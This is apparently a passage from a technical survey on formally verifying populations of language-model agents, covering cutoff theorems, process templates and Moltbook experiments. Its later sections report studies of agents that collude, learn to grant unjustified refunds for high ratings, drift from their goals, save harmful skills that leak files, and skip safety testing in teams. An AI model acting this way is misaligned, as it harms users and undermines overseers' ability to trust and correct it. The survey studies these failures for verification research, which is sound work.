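Reputations cause a further problem. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. Standing instructions told each agent to follow any other agent whose content it had upvoted several times. The rule singles out no particular name, so it is symmetric. But once agent 3 follows agent 57, it may treat agent 57's posts differently from identical posts by a stranger. Flooding relies on a newcomer being able to stand in for an agent whose steps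 it repeats, but a newcomer that repeats agent 57's every step has a different name, so it cannot stand in for agent 57 in agent 3's feed.

*Parameterized Broadcast Networks with Registers* (Guillou, Mascle and Waldburger, 2023) avoids this problem by copying whole groups of agents. Each agent has finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each of which can hold a name. A message carries one name, and an agent that receives it can store that name or compare it with one in a register. Broadcasts are unreliable, so any subset of the agents may receive a given message. To get a second agent into agent 57's state, the proof repeats the entire run with new agents that have new names. The copy of agent 3 then follows the copy of agent 57, and neither group receives the other's messages.

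The copying argument therefore still holds, but the calculations become much harder. With one register per agent, deciding whether any agent can reach a given state is NP-complete. With more registers it is still decidable, but the worst-case time grows even faster than for the broadcast systems described earlier. If a message can carry two names, the question is undecidable. Whether all the agents can be in a given state at the same time is also undecidable, even with one name per message. An agent that keeps a score for everyone it meets does not fit the model, because the number of registers is fixed in advance and the agent may meet more agents than that.

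### One approver and many workers

Consider a team on one set of weights, with a single approver and any number of workers. A worker may merge its draft only with the approver's consent. Since the approver differs from the workers only in its prompt, it is tempting to make the role another free choice, so that an agent in the new state can become either an approver or a worker. But then two agents can both choose to be the approver. The claim that there is never more than one,

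∀ i ≠ j: G ¬(approverᵢ ∧ approverⱼ)

is true of the real team and false in the model.

Putting conditions on the choice does not prevent a second approver if they are all "some" guards. If agent 1 becomes the approver in some run, an added agent can copy its every step, as in the monotonicity proof for fair runs, and become an approver too. Esparza describes the same effect in crowds whose members only meet in pairs or share a variable without a lock. These crowds cannot produce a single leader if all members start in the same state. Crowds with broadcast can produce one, because the first process to send a certain message becomes the leader, and all the others must receive it and become followers.

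An "every" guard would also work, by letting an agent become the approver only if no other agent is one. But the workers need a "some" guard to detect the approver's consent, and there is no general method for verifying protocols that mix the two kinds of guard.

The repair is to take the approver out of the population. In the system A‖Bⁿ, A is the approver and B is the worker template. There is only one A by construction, and no step of the proof ever copies it. Approver and workers can then have these steps:

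- approver: idle → approving, if some worker is in submitted
- approver: approving → idle, at any time
- worker: drafting → submitted, at any time
- worker: submitted → merged, if the approver is in approving
- worker: merged → drafting, at any time

All the guards are "some" guards and a worker has three states, so the cutoff for claims about the approver and k workers is 3 + k + 1 workers.

Suppose each approval is meant for only one draft. This requirement can fail with just two workers if both submit, the approver moves to approving, and both merge before it returns to idle. The same copying argument explains why: any worker that merges could have a copy that follows it and merges on the same approval. Making the approver a separate process protects its role but does not tie an approval to a particular draft.

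The train model can do that if approval is a joint step of the approver and exactly one worker, which moves the worker from submitted to merging and the approver from free to busy. A second joint step finishes the merge, returning the worker to drafting and the approver to free. This is the tunnel example, with the approver as the controller and merging as the tunnel. It meets the condition for a cutoff, so checking a system with two workers, which has eight reachable states, proves that no two workers ever merge at once, however many there are. With real agents, software outside the model would have to ensure that the joint steps happen together.

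Real teams have roles like this. When Anthropic had an AI agent run a shop as an experiment, it gave the shopkeeper a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash with a special tool for objectives and key results. According to The Decoder, the manager was there to set business goals and approve strategies. It would need to be a separate process, both because there is only one manager and because it has a special tool.

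A single special process can make verification much harder. Esparza reports that, for processes that communicate in pairs, checking whether any of them can reach an unsafe state takes polynomial time if they all start alike. If one leader is present from the start, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable in exponential memory. The problem is easier if the processes communicate only through a shared variable without locks. Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar (2013) showed in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems* that checking safety is then coNP-complete for one leader and any number of identical contributors.

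The difference depends on whether the leader can give contributors distinct identities. If a process can read a message and erase it in a single step, only one contributor receives each message, so the leader can send a different identity to each. Without such steps, several contributors can always read the same message, so they remain anonymous. A team that starts as interchangeable copies can therefore acquire distinct identities as it runs, if its members have a way to claim things exclusively.

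### The agents on Moltbook

The agents on the forum Moltbook vary in weights, tools and memory. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that the forum grew to over 2.8 million registered agents, and Wilson and colleagues report that humans have verified over 200,000. The agents run on frameworks such as OpenClaw, which keeps a folder of text files for each agent covering its personality, operating rules, tools, user and memories, among other things. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on OpenClaw, names Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B as the default models, but users can also choose models from other companies, including Google and OpenAI.

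To separate some of these factors, Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. All 13 followed the same routine of reading, commenting, upvoting and posting. Nine used Gemini 2.5 Flash: one with default settings, four with different personality files, and four with different rules on autonomy and memory. The other four each used a different model.

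| What varied | Model | Average words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Personality file (4 agents) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23.4 | 4 to 9 |
| Autonomy and memory (4 agents) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 to 93 | 5.0 to 18.6 | 4 to 11 |
| Model (4 agents) | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96 to 216 | 0 to 2.6 | 1 to 6 |

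The widest range in output length, from 9 words to 261, is between agents with the same weights. They can still be treated as copies in spite of this difference, because OpenClaw inserts the personality file into the system prompt. The file is therefore part of the initial state, and either agent could have received the other's. The four agents on different models varied less in length but may need separate templates, so how differently two agents behave is a poor guide to whether they are copies. Differences in behavior matter more for testing, since a test of the 9-word agent would reveal little about the 261-word one.

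The results on memory are harder to interpret. Among agents with low autonomy, the one with memory took part in four communities and the one without it in 11. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory does not become attached to particular communities. But among agents with high autonomy, the one with memory took part in more communities than the one without it, eight compared with five. Each condition had only one agent, so either difference could be chance. Runs of one model can diverge even on identical input, and these agents were reading a live forum, so their input could also differ.

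In an earlier experiment in 2023, Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents in a simulated town, where they spread rumours and formed relationships. Wilson and colleagues report that this behaviour came mainly from memory and reflection and less from the initial prompts. Whichever matters more, the prompt and the memories are both part of the state (x, m), so two agents with the same model and harness are still copies of one process when their prompts or memories differ.

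Some of the variation on Moltbook comes from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that the most famous episodes, such as agents founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity, were overwhelmingly human-driven. Li could tell because OpenClaw agents post at regular intervals unless a human prompts them. A template can represent these prompts as inputs that any agent may receive at any time. The models and tools are a bigger obstacle, because a cutoff for several templates needs a finite list of those templates before the check begins, and Moltbook users can connect an agent with a new model or tool whenever they like.

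## Whether an agent is a finite-state process, and when its size matters

Agents that run on the same frozen model with the same harness and tools share a template. Each state of the template is a pair (x, m) of a context and a memory. The cutoff for "some" guards, ∣B∣ + k + 1, is finite only if the template has finitely many states, and useful only if it has few.

### The number of contexts

Take a vocabulary of T = 100,000 tokens and a window of K = 200,000. Any token can stand at any position, so the number of full windows is

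T^K = (10^5)^200,000 = 10^1,000,000

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of count to describe a language model as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. Each possible context is a state. Generating a token adds it to the end of the context and, once the window is full, removes the oldest token. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts, and Zekri and colleagues could extract its complete table of probabilities. For GPT-3, they put the number of possible one-token steps at about 10^9632.

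Newer models have far more possible contexts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a context length of 131,072, which makes about 10^695,000 contexts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of a million tokens.

Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones as T·b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. If b is 10, the example still has 10^200,004 plausible contexts. We can't simply leave the gibberish out of a proof, because almost any text can enter the window from a web page or a tool's output.

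The agent without its memory is therefore a finite-state process, and the cutoff theorem applies to it. But using the theorem would require checking a system of more than 10^1,000,000 agents. Emerson and Kahlon's shortcut, which avoids checking a population, takes time quadratic in the size of the template, or about 10^2,000,000 steps.

An exact template would also exclude very little. Language models normally give every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, and Zekri and colleagues use this to show that any full window can eventually follow any other. A nondeterministic template ignores probabilities, so it would allow the model to write any text. Settings that discard unlikely tokens rule out some texts, but someone must then work out which texts remain possible from each context.

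### Memory outside the window

An agent with unlimited external memory is not finite-state. The point goes back to Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. A deterministic model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, so Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external memory, a dictionary that stores values under names. In each cycle, a short program fetches the next prompt from the dictionary, fills in stored values and sends the prompt to the model. It then stores any values assigned in the model's output and repeats until the next instruction is "halt".

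With the right prompts, this system simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. The machine has 15 states and two tape symbols. Each prompt depends only on the current state and symbol, so there are at most 30 prompts, and Schuurmans could confirm that the simulation is exact by checking the model's output for each. The model's weights don't change, and a finite automaton could do the surrounding program's simple text matching and counting. The extra power therefore comes from the dictionary's unlimited size.

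It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever halt, even when the agent runs alone. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can reach the same computational power without a separate memory by continually extending its own text. The text beyond the context window serves as storage.

Real storage is finite, but a one-gigabyte memory has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible contents, so treating it as infinite loses little. Agents use storage beyond their context windows. Claude Fable 5 has a window of 500,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, but Anthropic reports that the model stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its outputs using its own notes.

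### Counting guards instead of states

For "every" guards, the cutoff for claims about k agents is k + 1 however large the template is. Jacobs and Sakr found a similar escape for "some" guards. They argue that communication between processes should matter more for the cutoff than what happens inside them. In the readers and writers protocol, for example, only two of the five states, reading and writing, appear in any guard. They prove that without fairness,

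∣G∣ + k + 1

is also a cutoff, where ∣G∣ is the number of distinct guards in the templates. The earlier drafting and reviewing example has four states but only one guard, so its cutoff for claims about one agent falls from 6 to 3.

To see what this does for large agents, suppose that the harness displays a public status s for each agent, such as planning, reviewing or testing. An agent's state is now (x, m, s). Let there be three guarded steps:

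- an agent may start drafting if some other agent is planning
- an agent may merge if some other agent is reviewing
- an agent may release if some other agent is testing

The guard for merging is the set of all states with s = reviewing. It contains at least 10^1,000,000 states, one for every context a reviewer might have, but it counts as one guard. For claims about two agents, the cutoff is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, whatever the size of the agents' contexts.

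The proof changes one step of flooding. In the original construction, a separate process waits in each state that the large run visits. If agent 57 is the first to review and agent 83 reviews later with a different context, those are two states, so flooding needs two processes. Jacobs and Sakr instead choose one representative state for each guard, the first state in the guard that any copy of B reaches. One process follows agent 57 into reviewing and stays there. The guard doesn't depend on the reviewer's context, so this process satisfies it in the small run even when agent 83 is the one satisfying it in the large run.

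This is consistent with the proof that ∣B∣ + k + 1 is tight, because the system in that proof needs a separate guard for each of B's states. The tightness result covers all templates of a given size, whereas the new cutoff uses more information about the particular template.

The gain disappears for fair runs, where the cutoff is ∣B∣ + ∣G∣ + k. Under fairness, a representative cannot wait forever in a state that every process in the large run eventually leaves. It has to leave too, perhaps while another state in the same guard is still occupied and other agents still depend on that guard. The construction therefore again needs one process for each state that the large run visits only finitely often. For the agents above, that could again mean 10^1,000,000 processes, so the small cutoff does not help with most liveness claims.

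Deadlock results for "every" guards have a different problem. The cutoff of 4 for the repository lock required each guard to exclude only one state. In the three-state template, the guard excludes only the editing state. In the full template, it excludes every state with the status editing, one for each combination of context and memory, so the cutoff doesn't carry over without further argument.

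Jacobs and Sakr state their theorem for finite templates, so it does not directly cover agents with unlimited memory. Their argument for "some" guards without fairness seems to extend to these agents because it does not depend on listing the states. It requires a finite number of guards and a first moment at which each guard becomes true, which exists in any run. This extension is an inference from the proof, not a published result, and it would give only a cutoff, not a way to check the system at that size.

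### Free text as a source of guards

In the example, agents influence each other only through their public status. If they also read each other's messages, a step in which an agent reads the message w has the guard "some other agent is showing w" and adds w to the reader's context. Different messages lead to different contexts, so merging their guards would make the description coarser. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible messages of just ten tokens, and the cutoff is again far too large to use.

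Putting the text in a shared repository does not avoid this. The repository can be modeled as the single process A, whose size doesn't affect the cutoff. But ∣G∣ includes A's guards as well as B's, and A needs a different guarded step for every text that an agent might write into it.

The true cutoff may still be small, because most differences in wording probably do not affect whether a claim such as mutual exclusion holds. Two messages can share a guard if the reader would do the same things after either one, apart from differences that do not affect the claim. This is hard to establish for a language model, which may respond differently to two messages that a person would consider equivalent. A fixed list of message types would keep the number of guards small if nothing else in a message could affect its reader.

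### The six agents that remain

A cutoff of six reduces verifying any number of agents to verifying six. With 10^1,000,000 contexts each, those six still have 10^6,000,000 joint states to verify. Jacobs and Sakr point out that, with a cutoff, the parameterized problem is decidable exactly when the problem for a fixed number of processes is decidable. For agents with unlimited memory, the fixed-number problem is undecidable in general, even for one agent.

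Testing six agents is not a substitute for verifying all their possible runs. The theorem guarantees that if some large population can violate the claim, then some run of six agents violates it too. But that run may require three of the agents to stop at particular moments and wait indefinitely, which real agents might almost never do, so tests could miss it. A large population might violate the claim far more often, because many more of its agents could be in the right state at the right time.

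There has been some progress on verifying a fixed number of neural agents with memory. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, consider agents controlled by recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. At step t, an agent receives an observation o and uses its hidden state h to choose an action a:

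(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ)

The environment is nondeterministic and the agents may see only part of it. The method requires networks and environments that piecewise-linear formulas can describe or approximate.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that claims about a bounded number of steps are decidable. A computer can write out the equations for each step and give them to a solver for linear constraints in which some variables take only whole-number values. Claims with an unbounded "always" or "eventually" are undecidable in general. For those, the paper offers three partial methods. The first unrolls the system to a fixed depth. The second looks for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. The third looks for an inductive invariant, a set that contains all the initial states and that no step can leave. They can settle different claims:

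| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasso search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inductive invariant | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" means that the method can succeed, not that it always will. Any of the three may end without an answer.

There is also a trade-off between speed and precision. A fast technique calculates only upper and lower bounds for each number and passes them on to the next step. In one small example, a network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and its output z starts at 0 and follows the rule

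zₜ = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁)

The first inner term is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 2. The second is never smaller than the first, so z is always 0. Treating the terms as independent ignores this relation and gives an upper bound for z of 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that z is at most 2 after three steps, which the slower exact method does prove.

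The largest network in the experiments, with two layers of 32 recurrent units, controlled a simulated lunar lander. Checking the lander's angle after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with at least 1,392 for the fastest earlier method. Hosseini and colleagues also proved that a smaller network would keep a pole balanced on a cart forever, which took less than 12 seconds for each of four limits on the angle. For a different network on the same task, two of the four checks ran out of time after 10,000 seconds. The multi-agent tests had two or four agents and at most nine steps, and the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. A language-model agent has billions of parameters and may generate thousands of tokens before it uses a tool, so applying these methods to one directly is a long way off.

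### Any number of processes with unlimited data

Some methods handle any number of processes without using a cutoff or listing states. They describe sets of states with formulas, so a formula that does not refer to an agent's context covers all contexts at once.

One such method is the backward search that Felli and colleagues used for their robots and cannon. It starts from a formula for the bad states and calculates which states could lead there in one step, then in two, and so on. The system is unsafe if the search reaches an initial state, and safe for every number of agents if the search stops finding new states first. The search makes both checks with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about data such as numbers and arrays can be true.

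The repository lock shows how this works. Suppose that the lock is now a shared variable: an agent that starts editing changes it from free to taken, and an agent that stops editing sets it to free. The search goes as follows:

1. The bad states are those in which two agents are editing.
2. One step earlier, one agent is editing, another is trying, and the lock is free.
3. One step before that, one agent is editing, another is idle, and the lock is free.
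4. Any earlier state is already covered, because only an agent that stopped editing could have freed the lock, and then two agents were editing before it stopped.

Each of these states includes an agent that is editing, but every agent starts idle, so the search proves mutual exclusion for any number of agents. The proof also holds for agents with contexts and memories of any size, as long as the three steps use the lock in this way.

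Felli and colleagues prove that if agents' actions are interleaved, the search gives only correct answers and finds every violation, but it may run forever on a safe system. They guarantee that it stops if the formulas satisfy a locality condition, which roughly forbids comparing one agent's variables with another's. The condition allows "agents 1 and 2 are both at waypoint A" but not "agents 1 and 2 are at the same place". If all agents that can act must act at the same time, the formulas have to refer to all agents, and the search may report violations that cannot occur, though its "safe" answers remain correct. The published framework gives each agent finitely many local states, but Felli and colleagues say that the underlying theory also allows unlimited data.

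Sánchez and Sánchez (2013), in *Parametrized Invariance for Infinite State Processes*, start from processes with unlimited data. To prove that a claim about k processes always holds, they check three things:

- the claim holds at the start
- no step by one of the k processes can make it false
- no step by one other, arbitrary process can make it false

One outsider is enough because the processes are symmetric and only one moves at a time. A program with t steps gives 1 + t(k + 1) conditions to check, regardless of how many processes are running. For mutual exclusion under the lock, t is 3 and k is 2, which makes 10 conditions.

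Two of the 10 fail at first, both for the step from trying to editing. If agent 1 is trying, agent 2 is editing and the lock is free, mutual exclusion holds but agent 1's next step breaks it. The other failure is the same with the two agents exchanged. Neither situation ever arises, but mutual exclusion alone doesn't exclude them. A second claim does, that the lock is taken whenever an agent is editing. Proving the second claim requires mutual exclusion, since otherwise another editor could free the lock. Sánchez and Sánchez give a rule that allows claims to be used in each other's proofs, because each proof assumes only that the other claim held before the current step.

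They used the method on a sorted list with a lock on each entry, which any number of threads can search and change at the same time. Their tool could not prove directly that the list always stays well formed, but its small counterexamples helped them write five supporting claims, and the proof then succeeded. Proving the main claim took about 13 seconds with optimizations and exceeded 30 minutes without them.

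Unlimited data is therefore not an obstacle in itself. The method requires full symmetry, so process names may only be tested for equality. It proves only safety properties, and people have to supply the supporting claims. It also needs a decision procedure for the data, meaning an algorithm that settles whether each condition is true. Such procedures exist for locks, lists and numbered tickets. If the harness controls every change to the lock, we can prove from the harness code alone that an editing agent holds it. But if nothing checks an agent's messages, the claim that it never includes a password in one depends on what the model writes in each context. The formula for the step that writes a message would then have to include the network's weights.

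## What learning and group behaviour do to a fixed process description

All the methods described so far fix the list of allowed steps before a run begins. Agents, however, change as they collect context, write notes and install tools, and when developers replace their weights. They may also behave differently in a group than alone. A proof still applies to them only if the template already allowed the new behaviour.

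### What a proof for one version covers

Suppose that version 1 of an agent can take the steps in δ₁, and version 2 the steps in δ₂. A proof for version 1 covers all runs, for every n, in which the agents start in the initial state and take only steps from δ₁. If δ₂ has a step that δ₁ lacks, version 2 has runs that the proof does not cover. If version 2 only removes steps, each of its runs is also a run of version 1, so safety properties proved for version 1 still hold.

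Liveness properties may not hold after an update removes a step. If the lock template loses the step from editing to idle, there are still never two editors, but nobody else gets a turn after the first edit. Updates do cause losses like this. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents became worse at earlier tasks whether they updated their workflow, skills, model or memory.

Proving each version correct separately does not prove a mixed population correct either. Suppose agents on version 1 signal that they are editing by creating a lock file, agents on version 2 do so by marking an entry in the task list, and each agent checks only for its own version's signal. Mutual exclusion then holds for any number of agents that all run the same version, but an agent on version 1 and an agent on version 2 can edit at the same time.

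Switching all agents at the same moment does not solve this, because agent 1 may be in the middle of an edit. Agent 2, now on version 2, would find no mark in the task list and start editing too. The proof for version 2 does not cover this case because it assumes that every agent starts idle. The two proofs would be enough if the agents switched only when all of them were idle and carried nothing over from version 1.

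Otherwise, the proof needs one template that allows both versions and the change between them:

δ ⊇ δ₁ ∪ δ₂ ∪ {upgrade steps}

For the lock, this template has six states, three for each version, and an upgrade step from idle₁ to idle₂. A search with two agents then finds the fault. In general, doubling the states raises the cutoff for "some" guards from ∣B∣ + k + 1 to 2∣B∣ + k + 1. For "every" guards, the cutoff for safety claims is still k + 1. But the liveness results for "every" guards require an agent to return to its initial state, and an upgraded agent never returns to idle₁. Anything else an agent learns and does not forget causes the same problem.

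*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes an agent as a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow, with a rule that updates them after each task. It argues that safety needs a check at every update and another when the updated agent acts. It reports little evidence on what happens when agents resume adapting after a repair. In verification, checking every update would require a new proof each time, unless the original template already allowed for the change.

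How much room a template needs depends on what changes:

| What changes | How a template can include it | What the proof loses |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Each agent's state already contains it | Nothing if the template is exact, but a coarse template must allow whatever any context can lead to |
| Memory | A larger local state, or the single process A if agents share the memory | Finiteness if the memory is unlimited, and the return to the initial state |
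| Tools and skills | A set of installed tools in each agent's state | A known list of steps, if agents write their own tools |
| Weights, for all agents at once | A version number held by A | Coverage of versions that do not exist yet |
| Weights, agent by agent | A version number in each agent's state, or one template per version | A small template, and any reliance on particular weights if each agent trains separately |

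### Context and memory

A coarse template merges many contexts into one state, such as idle. It is true only if it allows every step that any of those contexts can lead to.

Learning within a context often changes how likely a step is, but not whether it is possible. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model to use a coding tool, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool, keeping the results in its context. On hard problems, its tool use fell from 57.3% with no such history to 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. A nondeterministic template that allows the agent either to use the tool or to answer directly describes its behaviour correctly in every round. A template that required the tool for hard problems would have been wrong from the start, because the model answered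 about 43% of them without the tool before it had seen any easy problems.

Memories of harmless tasks can make agents less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of seven models fixed and let them collect memories only from harmless tasks. Every model then carried out harmful requests more often on all three benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 17% and 38%, so longer prompts were not the cause. In a version where agents kept adding memories, no model returned to its original level of safety.

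*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent initially refused 99.4% of harmful requests, but only 54.4% after three rounds of summarizing its own strategies on ordinary programming tasks. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

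The change can also be sudden. In another of their experiments, a simulated customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested its safety every ten rounds. Its safety was stable through round 50 but collapsed at round 60, so testing only the first 50 rounds would have given no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

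A template could include this lesson as a flag in the agent's state, which would double the number of states. Twenty such flags would multiply the number of states by about a million, and nobody has a list of all the lessons an agent might learn. The alternative is a template that allows a refund in every state. It stays accurate whatever the agent learns, but it cannot be used to prove that the agent gives refunds only when they are due.

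### Tools, skills and workflows

A template can include a finite list of tools, but agents that write their own tools have no such list. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight models, using 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could write and save a tool in the first task, and using that tool carelessly in the second was dangerous, for example because an archive contained a file path designed to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time.

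In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. Between tasks, they erased everything except the saved skills. Each of 25 episodes alternated harmful and harmless tasks and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a code repository so that it sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. When a later user asks only for the standard setup, the agent creates the same leak.

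Checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it reused them cut the harm rate in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that tried to preserve the useful parts of each skill had a harm rate of 5.3% and a completion rate of 52.0%.

A new skill can combine any actions that the agent's tools permit, so a template that covers all future skills has to allow those actions in any order. The proof can then rely only on limits that the agent cannot change, such as its permissions. If agents share a library, the library becomes part of the process A, and a procedure that one agent saves becomes available to all of them.

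Changes to the workflow alter the template even when the weights and tools stay the same. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve an agent's workflow for programming tasks. The search replaced a single call to the model with three independent attempts and a step that combined them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step could favour a more detailed answer even if it was more harmful.

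### New weights

If a developer updates all agents at once, the process A can hold the version number, and each agent's steps can depend on it. There is only one A, so the condition "A is on version 1" can be treated as either type of guard and so does not create a protocol with mixed guards.

But the agents may keep their old contexts after the switch. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a new model takes over an old one's context. An earlier evaluation, *Technical Report* (2025), had found that all the agents it tested drifted from their goals in long contexts. *Inherited Goal Drift* used that evaluation's simulated stock-trading task, in which the system prompt instructs the agent to maximize profit and other messages press it to reduce emissions instead.

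GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while the newer models hardly drifted. But when the newer models continued from GPT-4o-mini's context for ten more steps, several kept drifting from the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently stuck to it. Testing the newer models from a fresh start would have missed this, and so would a proof that covers only runs from the initial state.

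In a gradual rollout, both versions are active at the same time. A separate template for each version works only if no agent switches versions during the run. To cover switching, the proof must use the merged template with upgrade steps.

Agents may also train separately. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that trains a personal agent on its user's replies and the results of its tool calls, so each user's agent can end up with different weights. If all the agents started with the same weights and train by the same procedure, they are still copies in the formal sense, with the weights θ now part of the state (x, m, θ). But a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has about 10^38,500,000,000 possible settings. The proof now needs facts that hold for all the weights that training might produce, and can't rely on facts about one particular network.

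Training can also make models gradually less safe. Shao and colleagues found that models' safety declined steadily over 200 steps of training on tasks the models had generated themselves. For one model, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level.

### Conventions and collective bias

Groups can behave in unexpected ways even if their members' weights and tools stay the same. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran populations of 24 agents, with every agent in a population using the same model. Randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a short list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. The populations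 still settled on a single letter, by round 15 for three of the four models tested. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Given a choice between Q and M, a fresh Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game, the rate was 56.3%. The bias came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played Q and then M, and failed to match both times, chose M 55% of the time. An agent with the opposite history would choose Q 55% of the time if the model treated the letters alike, but it chose Q only 15% of the time.

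A test of a fresh agent covers only the state in which its memory is empty. Each game between two letters has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five games has

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

possible memories, and it reaches all but one of them by playing with others. That is few enough for an exact template. Because the model can choose either letter in most of these states, the nondeterministic template would allow either convention to win, and would also allow runs that never settle. It could be used to prove a safety property that holds whichever letter wins. It could not predict the winner, which depends on probabilities.

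A few agents with a different template can change the outcome for everyone. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The share of added agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

A shared history can also create tipping points. Han and colleagues had eight agents repeatedly decide whether to collude, with everyone's choices and rewards visible to all. Colluding benefited them only if enough agents took part. Collusion spread over three rounds when two or four agents were enough, even among agents the researchers had trained not to collude. Early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. Neither type of guard in the cutoff theorems can express a condition like "at least four agents are colluding".

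### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, they wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the given data. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

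| Model | Sepsis task: team's safety score minus single agent's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's gap on one task therefore poorly predicted its gap on the other, and testing the model alone would not have revealed either gap.

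On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice harmful results, and try to fix them. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across all the models from 24 points to 4. They explained less of the gap on the news task.

A template for these programmers would allow any of them to test the whole program but require none of them to. It would therefore have runs in which nobody tests the program, so the claim that someone eventually does would be false. The most reliable way to bring teams back to the level of a single agent was to make one programmer responsible for safety and have the manager write a safety specification. This also makes the claim easier to state, because testing becomes the job of one special process, like the approver in the earlier example. A proof would still have to assume that this agent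 tests the program.

Coordination is harder when agents serve different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios with shared resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs to run than the budget allowed. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

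As these teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% on Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% on GPT-5.6-sol. For Sonnet 5, that means about 2.6 active agents in a team of 4 and 1.6 in a team of 16. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

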